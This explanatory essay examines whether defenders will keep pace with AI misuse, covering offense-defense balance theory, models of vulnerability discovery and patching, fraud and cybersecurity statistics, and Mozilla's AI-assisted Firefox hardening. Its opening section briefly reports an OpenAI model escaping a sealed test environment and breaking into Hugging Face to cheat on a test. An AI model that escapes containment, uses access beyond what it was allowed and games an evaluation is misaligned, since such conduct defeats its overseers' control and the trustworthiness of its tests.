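# Whether defenders will keep pace with AI misuse

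## The claim that defenders will keep pace

AI misuse is the use of AI systems by people to harm other people. It includes cyberattacks and fraud, in which scammers use AI to produce fake messages, voices and videos. People also fear that a model could help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such malicious use from malfunctions, in which a system causes harm that nobody intended. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model got out of a sealed test environment and broke into the machine-learning platform Hugging Face to cheat on a test. This was a malfunction, but it would have been misuse if a person had sent the model there to do damage.

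AI is a dual-use technology, which means people can use it to protect or to harm. A model that can find flaws in a program will help both the company that wants to fix them and the thief who wants to exploit them. Many people conclude that defenders will keep pace with AI misuse because they will get the same improved tools as attackers. Defenders keep pace if they improve fast enough that a stated measure of harm, such as yearly losses to fraud, does not rise as attackers improve.

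This argument is most developed for software, and it uses a few terms from that field. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about but the software's maker does not. Exploitation is the use of a vulnerability in an attack, and a vulnerability can exist for years without being exploited. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and it protects only the machines that have it installed.

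A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers often run these models on their own servers, where they can refuse or cut off customers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the developer cannot later withdraw access. Bengio and colleagues add that users can more easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and can run it unmonitored.

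### Who makes the claim

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the boldest recent statement of this claim: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." In April 2026, when the Firefox team wrote this, it had just fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The team says security had favored the attacker until then. A browser has too many possible openings for its makers to check them all, and an attacker needs only one. Makers therefore aimed to make attacks so expensive that few could afford them. A rich and patient attacker could still spend months of skilled labor on a single flaw that no automatic tool would have caught. The team, which says the defects "are finite", expects this advantage to shrink once machines can find whatever a human expert can. Discovery then becomes cheap for everybody, and the maker gains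 most because it has to look everywhere.

The team warns that for the promise to hold, others may have to put this work ahead of everything else. A browser maker with a full-time security staff can do that, but many other software makers probably can't.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a much broader version of the claim in an interview that TIME published in February 2024. Meta was releasing its Llama models with open weights, and the interviewer asked what would happen if attack turned out to be stronger than defense. LeCun answered that AI should be opened up as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind", and then "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He compared the good systems to police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if AI were open. LeCun replied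 that many Americans already have access to very powerful weapons.

That does not really answer the objection. Open release gives both sides the same model on the same day, so the good side needs some other advantage to win, perhaps greater numbers or more computing power. LeCun also relied on a RAND study which, as he summarized it, found that the models of the time made it no easier to devise recipes for bioweapons. He did grant that future systems were "a different story", and this proved correct. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

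Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a related view from a theory of how technologies spread. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, and they treat misuse as a risk of an ordinary technology. A later essay from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares two policies. Nonproliferation tries to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, and they call it brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Resilience spreads defenses across society, but they do not expect it to develop by itself. They write that policymakers will end up taking extraordinary measures, which are more onerous and work less well, unless they invest heavily in resilience.

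### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole chain of reasoning. A charitable reconstruction would be:

1. Earlier dual-use technologies went this way: attackers gained from them, and defenders kept up.
2. AI helps defense at least as much as it helps offense.
3. The improved defense reaches those exposed to attack in time.
4. Defenders get each new capability no later than attackers do.
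5. Society can bear what gets through in the meantime, and learns from it.

From these it follows that defenders will keep pace with AI misuse.

The appeal to history in premise 1 serves mainly as a reason to believe the other steps in the argument. If defenses spread in time before, they may well do so again. The usual precedent is the early internet, which the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reviews. In the late 1990s organizations connected computers much faster than they secured them. Large break-ins followed, and these led to safer ways of writing software, a cybersecurity profession, reporting rules and cyber insurance. Defenders did respond, but the National Academies draw the less comforting lessons that weaknesses can persist for a long time when capability grows faster than security, and that closing the gap took regulation, market pressure and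 new norms.

Most of the public debate is about premise 2, usually under the name "offense-defense balance". The balance is how effective spending on attack is compared with spending on defense, for a given kind of attack and given actors. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) makes an economic case for the defenders. Before language models, the most visible high prices for knowledge of vulnerabilities were paid by buyers who wanted to attack, since they could turn scarce exploits directly into money. Defensive work was concentrated in rich software vendors and a few research teams. AI lowers the cost of tasks useful to defenders, such as understanding unfamiliar code, demonstrating that a suspected flaw is real and drafting the fix, so more defenders can afford to take part.

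Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, disagrees. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), he accepts that AI has traditionally helped defenders by letting them do more and respond in real time, but he thinks frontier models may strengthen attackers more than defenders. Bengio and colleagues, writing with input from more than 100 experts, leave the question open.

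Even if premise 2 is true, the conclusion does not follow from it. In an invented example, a hospital needs 30 days to test and install a patch, and attackers need 40 days to turn an announced vulnerability into a working attack, so the hospital is protected ten days before the attack is ready. With AI, the software's maker finds and repairs flaws twenty times as fast, and attackers work ten times as fast. The attackers now need 4 days, but the hospital still needs 30 because its staff have to check that the patch does not disrupt the machines on the wards. The hospital is open to attack for 26 days, so it is worse off even though AI helped the software's maker more than the attackers.

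Premise 3 fails in the example, and some evidence casts doubt on it in practice. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* predicts that the bottleneck will begin even before a patch comes out, as reports of possible flaws become easy to produce and the scarce effort shifts to checking and ranking them, reviewing the fixes and fitting those into a release. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* similarly describes discovery speeding up while repair lags. It notes that on June 22, 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on company boards and executives to act within months, not years.

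*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses the term "trailing-edge" for organizations that run old software, staff their security poorly and struggle to follow best practice. Optimists often expect AI to make formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) routine. The paper accepts that this may happen at some well-equipped companies, but argues that most are not so well equipped.

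Defenders can have access to a tool without using it, which matters for premise 4. In *How we enhance cybersecurity defences before the attackers in an AGI world* (2025), cybersecurity executive Kemba Walden, Chua Kuan Seah of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song expect defenders to answer attacks with the same tools that attackers have. Success then depends on which side adopts the tools faster. A defender who has access on the first day but doesn't use it for a year is, in practice, a year late. Developers can try to favor defenders by restricting who may use a new model. The National Academies think such limits may slow the spread of offensive capabilities and gain time, but are unlikely to last while the technology spreads so quickly around the world.

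Premise 5 allows for some failures. No defense stops everything, and Bengio and colleagues expect that current ways of managing AI risk will fail to prevent some incidents, so they also discuss how societies absorb shocks and recover. How much a society can absorb changes over time and differs between kinds of misuse. The National Academies point out that the United States depends on digital infrastructure far more than it did 25 years ago, so a repeat of the early internet's trial and error would do more harm now. Fraud leaves defenders much more room to learn than an engineered epidemic would, because fraud losses mostly arrive one victim at a time and a bank can change its checks after the first few cases.

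### Catching up in the end, or no rise in harm on the way

People who agree that "defenders will keep up" may mean different things. The weak form of the claim is that defenders will eventually catch up, bringing harm back to its level before attackers had AI, or lower. The strong form, which is the only one that properly means keeping pace, adds that harm will not rise in the meantime.

Even if defenders eventually catch up, losses in the meantime can be very large. A writer in Lawfare led a bank's response to Code Red, Nimda and SQL Slammer, which were worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that exploited insecure Microsoft software. The bank had a strong security team and a vulnerability management program, but neither helped. Tom Johansmeyer's estimates, which the writer considers the best available, put the losses from such worms between 1999 and 2004 at over $250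 billion in 2025 dollars. The industry did eventually respond and build better defenses, but anyone who predicted in 1999 that losses would not rise in the meantime was badly wrong.

LeCun comes closest to the strong form of the claim, since he says bad actors "always" trail behind. The Firefox team is closer to the weak form. It admits that the flood of discoveries "can feel terrifying in the immediate term" and expects the good news to come later. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article argues for the weak form and against the strong one, predicting a lasting advantage for defense but a window for attackers while defenders are slow to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to place, because their confidence depends on investment that governments may not make.

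The National Academies reject the strong form of the claim for cyberattacks and treat the weak form only as a possibility. They judge that AI is likely to favor attackers in the near term by reducing the time and skill an attack takes. Over the longer term, it could favor defenders, given sustained investment and coordination. Giovanni Vigna, one of the authors, likewise says in the National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* that with investment and collaboration, AI "may shift the advantage to the defenders".

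Others decline to predict whether defenders will keep pace. Andrew Lohn, writing in May 2025 for CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, thinks defenders could gain more than attackers, provided that AI can reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm defenders and that defenders keep up with the faster discovery of vulnerabilities and new tactics. He calls that outcome "far from guaranteed". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats getting defense ahead of offense as a central challenge for research, and it lists tools that favor defenders and faster patching of critical infrastructure among the work still to do. This suggests that its contributors do not expect defense to get ahead without further work.

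The two forms also depend on the five premises in different ways. The weak form can hold even if attackers get a capability first and patches arrive late for years, provided that defense gains more in the long run and society can bear the losses until then. The strong form leaves no room for delay, because harm can rise while defenders wait for the capability or the people exposed wait for the defense. The weak form therefore depends more on premise 5 than its place at the end of the list suggests. That may be acceptable for most fraud, but for a biological attack, even the weak form requires that society could bear the first serious failure.

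## How to tell whether defense is keeping pace

Testing the claim in either form requires deciding what to measure, which even specialists find hard. The security writer Bruce Schneier reports in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* that people constantly ask him whether attackers or defenders are winning on the internet, and that he can give only a "hand-wavy answer". Most people use the offense-defense balance, a concept that political scientists developed to explain wars between states. It is more precise than most debates about AI suggest, and it measures something narrower than harm.

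### From armies to software

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) starts from a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis studied why states that only want to be safe still frighten each other into arms races, and argued that this gets worse when attack is easier than defense. He divided the advantage of attack into two parts: how much a dollar spent on attack achieves against a dollar spent on defense, and how much a state gains by striking first. Later writers mostly kept the comparison of spending and treated the gain from striking first as a separate subject.

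In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones expressed the offense-defense balance as a ratio of spending. If a state must invest $3 million to successfully attack a state that has invested $1 million in its defense, the balance is 3:1. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, by Glaser and Kaufmann, compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The two definitions are similar, but Lynn-Jones's implies that the ratio is the same at every scale, so an attacker would need $6 million against a defender's $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to what a particular defender has spent, so it can change when the defender spends more.

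Both definitions treat success as a plain yes or no. That suits the conquest of a country better than an attack on a power grid, which may half work. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore use a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Success can be anything countable, such as land taken or records stolen. From this function they derive two measures of the balance:

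- The ratio needed for success. Choose a level of success, find the smallest A that achieves it against a given D, and divide D by that A. A higher number means an easier attack, so Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third.
- The success expected from a given ratio. Hold the ratio of D to A fixed, at one to one for instance, and see how well the attacker does.

Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) had already proposed much the same pair in words. The formal version makes it easier to see what happens when both sides spend more.

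Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that divides D interceptors evenly among A incoming missiles. If each interceptor has an even chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets through hits the ship, the expected number of hits is A × (1/2)^(D/A). With 10 missiles and 10 interceptors, the expected number is 5. With 40 of each, it is 20, although the ratio is still one to one.

The ratio needed for success changes the same way. With no change in technology, an attacker who wants 5 hits needs 10 missiles against 10 interceptors, but only 20 missiles against 40 interceptors. The attacker only has to double its missiles when the defender quadruples its interceptors.

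More spending by both sides can also help the defender. A wall along half a border does little good if attackers can walk around it, so the second half is worth much more than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest the Maginot Line as an example. France did not extend these fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's 1940 plan exploited the gap. With twice the resources on both sides, the defense would plausibly have done better. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the search for software flaws to follow a similar course, helping attackers at first and defenders later.

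### Why a technology has no balance of its own

Whether AI favors offense depends on the kind of attack, the actors involved, and how much they spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that new technology can create a form of conflict, as computer networks did, change what a given investment achieves, as the machine gun did, or let both sides invest more. They expect the last effect to matter a great deal for AI, because running more copies of a program costs little. Such growth in investment helps the attacker in the missile example and the defender in the wall example.

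Military history has cases like this too. Van Evera writes that revolutionary France's mass armies strengthened the offense because they were large enough to march past border forts without leaving most of their men behind for a siege. By the First World War, armies had grown large enough to cover the whole western front, so attackers could no longer go around the defenders, and the further increase in size helped the defense. Railroads also favored defenders in that war, because they could rush troops to wherever the attack came, while an invader could not use the defender's lines.

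The answer also depends on who is defending. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton analyzed the costs and benefits of Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program. She concluded that the balance depends heavily on the capabilities of the organizations involved, and that attackers lose some of their advantage when the target is physical infrastructure. Because defenders differ so much, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* looks only at poorly secured, trailing-edge organizations.

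*Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) supports the same conclusion. Since 2008, companies with revenues above $1 billion have become about a third less likely to suffer a security incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely to suffer one. A single figure for the balance between attackers and defenders would average these two trends and be wrong for both groups.

By 2001 Lynn-Jones had himself stopped looking for one balance, and in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* he told scholars to accept that there are several. He compared measuring any of them to measuring inflation or a car's fuel economy, where the official figure rests on somewhat arbitrary conditions but can be compared from year to year. He imagined an annual exercise at an army training center. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on troops and weapons, and the attacking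 commander would get larger and larger sums until the attack succeeded in, say, 90 percent of trials. The sum the attacker needed would be that year's balance.

Researchers can now run something similar with AI agents, although the result depends heavily on what counts as a successful defense. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches in which each team defended one machine and attacked the other team's identical machine. Defenders did better than attackers if patching alone counts as success: defending agents patched at least one vulnerability in 54.3% of cases, while attacking agents gained access in 28.3%. But defenders patched a flaw and kept the machine fully available in only 23.9% of cases, and did both without any intrusion in 15.2%. Neither of these lower figures differs significantly from the attackers' rate. The agents ran on a model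 from May 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but anyone who repeats the test will still have to choose a definition of success.

Whether defenders keep pace depends on how the balance between offense and defense changes, so testing it doesn't require knowing who is ahead today. Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds no consensus among scholars on who is ahead, and likewise examines only which way AI will shift the present balance.

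### Four measures that can disagree

"Keeping pace" can refer to at least four quantities, which don't necessarily move together: the share of attempts that succeed, the total harm, the attacker's cost per unit of harm, and the worst single loss.

In a hypothetical example, criminals trying to defraud a bank's customers start using AI to write messages and imitate voices, and the bank starts using AI to screen payments.

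| | Before AI | After AI | Change for the bank and its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 100,000 | |
| Successful thefts | 200 | 500 | |
| Success rate per attempt | 2% | 0.5% | Better |
| Total stolen | $1 million | $2.5 million | Worse |
| Criminals' spending | $200,000 | $750,000 | |
| Criminals' cost per dollar stolen | 20 cents | 30 cents | Better |
| Largest single theft | $40,000 | $900,000 | Worse |

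The bank's new screening has made each theft attempt a quarter as likely to succeed. Criminals also spend more to steal each dollar. But they still keep 70 cents of it after costs, and they no longer need a person to write each message, so they try ten times as often. The largest theft came from one faked video call to a company's treasurer. A $30,000 cap on transfers would have reduced the largest loss, but total losses would still have risen.

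A bank executive could truthfully say that the bank's defenses had improved fourfold in a year when its customers lost two and a half times as much as the year before. Only the total loss and the worst single loss measure harm. The success rate and the attacker's cost help explain why harm changes, but neither can establish that defenders are keeping pace. The attacker's cost is close to what Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio measures. For ordinary fraud, the most useful measure is probably the total loss, adjusted for how much people use the service. The worst single loss matters more where one attack could do damage that a society cannot recover from.

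Real cybersecurity figures diverge in a similar way. Healey and Jain of Columbia University sorted published statistics into threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and found that defenders had improved a good deal on the first two. In 2011 companies took more than 400 days to detect and eject an intruder, according to the security firm Mandiant, and they now take about a dozen. The share of applications without any of the best-known serious flaws rose from 32 percent in 2020 to 52 percent in 2025, according to Veracode, which sells scanning tools.

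By most measures of harm, defenders lost ground even as their defenses improved. Companies now report 6.5 times more incidents each quarter than in 2008, and the median loss from an incident is about 15 times higher. Better reporting may account for some of the rise in incidents, but it would not easily explain the larger losses. Company growth doesn't explain them either, because median losses have also grown nearly eightfold relative to a firm's revenue. The trend in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is mixed. The gangs' revenue fell by 35 percent in 2024, but the number of victims stayed at or near its peak.

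Even a real shift in the balance between offense and defense may not change harm in the expected direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes harms as becoming less likely and less severe when the balance shifts toward defense. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, finds a more complicated pattern in wars between states. When offense has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and less destructive. States do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they need expensive armies to deter attack, and the wars that do occur are longer and more destructive. This pattern may not carry over to crime, since a bank does not deter thieves by threatening to attack them. But it does mean that one can't infer the balance from the number of deaths.

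### Whether the balance has ever changed much

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, does rely on such a count. His essay presents a strong version of premise 1, that defenders kept up with earlier dual-use technologies. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, but he sees no matching change in cybersecurity, where attacks still happen but have not taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable change in the frequency or damage of biological attacks. His main evidence is a graph of deaths in war per head of the world's population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though warfare went from swords to airstrikes. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different has a heavy burden of proof.

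His explanation, which he calls underdeveloped, is that attackers and defenders are mostly the same actors. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need good security of their own. A technology that makes attack easier therefore also endangers attackers, so the balance of power may hardly change.

The deaths shown in the graph do not measure the offense-defense balance. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that the balance usually describes two opponents and a particular territory, and that the theory itself predicts drawn-out wars when defense is strong. The two world wars were the deadliest in about 300 years, even though the balance shifted between them. In Van Evera's account, machine guns, barbed wire, trenches and railroads gave defenders an enormous advantage in the First World War, and tanks with a new doctrine for using them restored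 the power of the offense by the Second. Van Evera also lists earlier reversals, such as when cannons overcame medieval fortresses and new fortifications then withstood cannons.

The graph's logarithmic scale also makes the history look calmer than it was, because a rise from 2 deaths per 100,000 people to 20 takes up as much space as a rise from 20 to 200. *Thoughts* notes that no conflict before 1600 exceeded 100 deaths per 100,000, while several did in each later century. One commenter replied that wars may have come to involve more countries at once without becoming deadlier for each of them. By the commenter's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population, but it hardly shows in a world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet. This is probably part of the explanation, but it is not very reassuring if the worst single loss is what matters,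 because countries that suffer together have fewer neighbors able to help.

The evidence from computing is weaker still. Healey and Jain write that in the 1970s a locked room was enough to keep a computer secure, and that attackers gained the advantage once people connected computers to networks. Defenders have spent decades trying to reverse that large shift. Sequencing only reads DNA, so cheaper sequencing does not by itself let anyone make a pathogen. Biological attacks have also been so rare that a change in their frequency would be hard to detect.

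Where harm stayed level, people spent money to keep it there. Tabarrok mentions that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, almost a fivefold increase. He considers this in line with the growth of the economy and of the part of it that is online. But the stability he describes includes the effect of that spending, so anyone who uses it to predict that AI misuse will stay under control is also predicting that defenders will keep spending, and will spend more if attackers improve faster.

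Past survival is also a selected sample. A commenter who writes as gwern observed that a full-scale nuclear war could not appear on such a graph. States could have built far more destructive bombs than they did, but they had no practical use for them, and perhaps fewer than ten governments were ever in a position to make that choice. Although the data cover six centuries, they contain only a handful of cases in which someone could have destroyed a civilization and had to decide whether to prepare to do so.

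If Tabarrok is right that the balance held because attackers had something of their own to defend, it may not hold against attackers who don't. Wei Dai made this objection in the comments, giving the example of a person who wants to destroy the world with an AI-designed bioweapon. David Manheim added that the better the explanation fits the past, the more reason there is to worry about AI and biology. Criminals fall somewhere in between. A ransomware gang has servers and money to protect, but it can attack a hospital without relying on an equally vulnerable hospital itself.

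A narrower claim survives, close to one Ben Stewart made in reply to Tabarrok, that technology can greatly shift the balance between offense and defense without determining how often or how fiercely states fight. Scholars dispute even that. Van Evera argues that wars are far more likely when conquest is easy, while Lynn-Jones describes several tests in which offense-defense theory failed to explain the frequency of wars or the outcomes of battles. The historical record counts against a forecast that harm must rise simply because a powerful technology is spreading, and Tabarrok is right to ask for a specific reason to expect it.

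However, it gives premise 1 only limited support. Over centuries, among opponents who each had something to lose, harm per head did not climb steadily with technology. This fits the weak form of the claim, that defenders catch up eventually. It is only weak evidence for the strong form, because a flat trend over six centuries can include decades in which one side had a decisive advantage. *Thoughts* points out that a conquered society gains nothing if its conqueror later has to go on the defensive. Another commenter on Tabarrok's essay credits the Mongols with a lead of about 60 years from better logistics, long enough to conquer much of Asia.

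## Finding flaws when their number is finite

The Firefox team's optimism depends on the idea that a program contains a limited number of flaws, so a defender who keeps removing them should eventually run out. But attackers search the same program, and better tools speed up both searches. Garfinkel and Dafoe built a small model that predicts when more searching by both sides helps attackers and when it helps defenders.

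### The discovery model

The model covers a system over a fixed period. The attacker is anyone who wants zero-days in it, and the defender is everyone who wants its flaws patched, taken together. The system has N vulnerabilities. The attacker spends effort A and the defender effort D, in units chosen so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect to hold is then

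E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The rest of the formula is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions:

- The two searches are independent, so the defender is no more likely to find a flaw because the attacker has found it.
- Nobody adds new flaws during the period.
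- Each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until none are left to find.

The formula also assumes that a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it, but the attacker can still use it until it is fixed.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides spend the same effort. At 10 units of effort each, the attacker finds 10 flaws, the defender has missed 90 percent of them, and the attacker holds 9 zero-days. That number peaks at 25 when each side spends 50 units, then falls to 9 at 90 units and zero at 100.

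When both sides go from 10 units to 11, each finds one more flaw, and the number of zero-days rises. There is a 90 percent chance that the defender doesn't know about the attacker's new flaw, but only a 10 percent chance that the attacker already had the defender's. The attacker therefore gains about 0.9 of a zero-day and loses about 0.1. At 90 units each, these odds are reversed and one more unit each lowers the number, because the defender probably already knows about the attacker's new flaw, while the defender's new flaw was probably one of the attacker's zero-days.

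Attackers gain in the early phase only because both sides are searching more. Extra effort by the defender alone always reduces the attacker's supply.

An attacker who needs only one zero-day has an easier task than these totals suggest. The attacker needs 2 units of effort to expect one zero-day if the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, 10 units if the defender has found 90, and 100 units if the defender has found 99. Finding the last few flaws therefore protects the system much more than finding the first 50, and a defender who stops at 90 percent misses most of the benefit.

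### Where defenders can cover every opening

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same rise and fall in a model of ground invasions. They trace both to four conditions, which together are sufficient, though not necessary, for growing effort to help the attacker first and the defender later:

- Local defense superiority. An attack achieves almost nothing at an opening that the defender has fully covered.
- Defensive saturation. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every opening.
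- Gap exploitation. At some lower level of investment, the attacker can cover at least one opening much better than the defender does, and gains something there.
- Aggregative success. The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at even one opening, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

The Normandy landings are an example of gap exploitation. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so the German army had to spread its troops over many plausible sites. If both sides had had much larger armies, Germany might have been able to hold each one comfortably.

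Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition. To protect the warship from the earlier example completely, the defender would need enough interceptors in the air to block every path to the ship. Well before then, the interceptors would probably get in each other's way or hit friendly forces. In that case, if both sides added missiles, more would hit the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible against swarms of drones, because defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

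The paper leaves phishing (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords) and attacks with pathogens to later work. Defending against phishing looks more like missile defense than like fixing software flaws. A software maker can fix a flaw once for everyone who installs the patch, but a bank has no similar fix for customers who believe a convincing lie. The model's optimistic long-run result therefore does not carry over to AI misuse in general.

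### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Finding a flaw hurts attackers only if they already knew about it or would have found it later. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that this happens often. He reasoned that if finding and fixing flaws made software safer, the supply of flaws in any one release should shrink, and new ones should turn up more slowly over time.

Rescorla tested this with vulnerabilities published between 1997 and 2002. He found no reliable slowdown in discovery in any of the four products he followed, which were Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. His most favorable estimate was that half of the flaws disappear in about 2.5 years, but it came from pooled data that he expected to exaggerate the effect,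 and the data were also consistent with no decline at all.

If the supply is that large, attackers will probably never find the particular flaw that a defender has just found. Rescorla concluded that publishing it, even together with a patch, can do more harm than good. Publication tells every attacker about the flaw while many machines stay unpatched for months. Call the damage from these attacks C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, there is some probability p that attackers discover the flaw themselves. They then do extra damage in secret, C_priv, before the flaw becomes public anyway. Publishing is the better choice only if

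p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would do half as much damage as public ones, p has to be above two thirds. Rescorla thought the real figure was far lower. He did not apply this to all research, and accepted that finding flaws automatically might well be worthwhile. He also recommended wider use of automatic patching, which lowers C_pub and so makes publication more attractive.

In the discovery model, Rescorla's software has a very large N and a small D, so the defender has found almost none of the flaws and the attacker keeps nearly every one it finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this for low levels of effort. The disagreement is about how large N is compared with the effort each side can make. AI has greatly increased that effort since Rescorla wrote, so his data cannot settle the question for today's software.

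Later studies also mostly found low rates of rediscovery. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and put the rate at 12.7 percent, compared with earlier estimates of 1 to 9 percent. In Lawfare's *What You See Is What You Get*, the researchers corrected their figure for the Chrome browser from 10.8 percent to between 6 and 9 percent. A 2017 RAND study, which Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the most sophisticated analysis, also supports Rescorla, though not conclusively. So before AI, an attacker with a zero-day had little reason to fear that someone else would soon find it.

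Those rates come largely from people with different habits looking at different parts of the code. If attackers and defenders run similar AI models over the same program, their discoveries may overlap much more, which Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate would help the defender. Suppose each side finds 50 of 100 flaws. If they search independently, the attacker holds 25 zero-days. If the defender has also found 40 of the attacker's 50, the attacker holds 10, and if both sides find the same 50, the attacker holds none. If their discoveries were identical at every level of effort, the early phase in which attackers gain would not occur.

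A finite number of flaws helps defenders only if their model is about as good as the attackers' and they use it in time. A company that last searched its code with an older model may have removed the flaws easiest to find, but an attacker with a newer model can find the ones it missed.

### Flaws that arrive with new code

Developers keep changing most software that matters, and some of their changes introduce flaws, so the defender has to remove flaws faster than developers add them. In a made-up example, developers add 10 flaws a month, and at the end of each month the defender finds and fixes half of all the flaws in the program. The number left after each search settles at 10. If the defender finds and fixes 90 percent each time, it settles at about 1. A thorough defender can therefore keep the number of flaws small, though not at zero.

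Developers now write much of their code with AI, which may introduce more flaws and make them harder to find. In a footnote to its optimistic announcement, Mozilla concedes that programs written this way could become too complex for people to understand, and that their flaws could grow in complexity at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. It wants developers to keep critical software understandable.

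The same tools can check code before release. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a plan to scan each change as developers add it to Firefox. A flaw that the maker catches at this stage never reaches users, so nobody has to install a patch for it. Attackers don't get this chance to search first, which may be the maker's most durable advantage.

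The assumption that discoveries grow steadily with effort is also too simple, since the last flaws are usually the hardest to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that diminishing returns do not change the basic pattern. However, diminishing returns do mean that the defender needs more effort to find the last few flaws, and finding those provides most of the protection.

### When finding a flaw does not fix it

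The model's least realistic assumption is that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to confirm the flaw and write, test and release a patch, and users have to install it. To account for this delay, one can multiply the defender's discoveries by f, the share that it fixes before an attacker can use them. The table shows the result for 100 flaws and equal effort. The values of f are illustrations, not estimates.

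| Effort on each side | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix 80% in time | If they fix 10% in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 47.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 | 81.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 90 |

If defenders fix only 10 percent of the flaws in time, attackers have 90 usable flaws when both sides search as hard as they can. These are not strictly zero-days, because the software's maker knows about all of them. But the maker is still worse off than when neither side was searching very hard.

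If defenders fix a fraction f of the flaws they find in time, and both sides spend effort x, the attacker has x − f × x²/N usable flaws. This number rises until x reaches N/(2f), which is beyond N if f is below one half. More searching by both sides can therefore start to help defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find before the attacker can use them. Running the same AI model as the attacker makes little difference when defenders fix few flaws. If each side spends 50 units and defenders fix 10 percent of what they find, the attacker has 45 usable flaws when both sides find the same ones, instead of 47.5.

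The calculation treats all flaws as equally dangerous. Defenders usually fix the worst ones first, so a real defender who could fix only 10 percent would do somewhat better than the table suggests. Even so, discovery can far outpace repair. In *Vulnerability Finding*, Shostack charted early results from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to give selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. At that point, 23,019 initial finds had led to 88 published advisories.

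### What happened with Firefox

Firefox is one of the best-documented tests of these ideas. In February 2026 its team began searching the browser with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, the model scanned nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 distinct reports, of which 22 turned out to be security flaws. Fourteen of those were high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws the team fixed in 2025.

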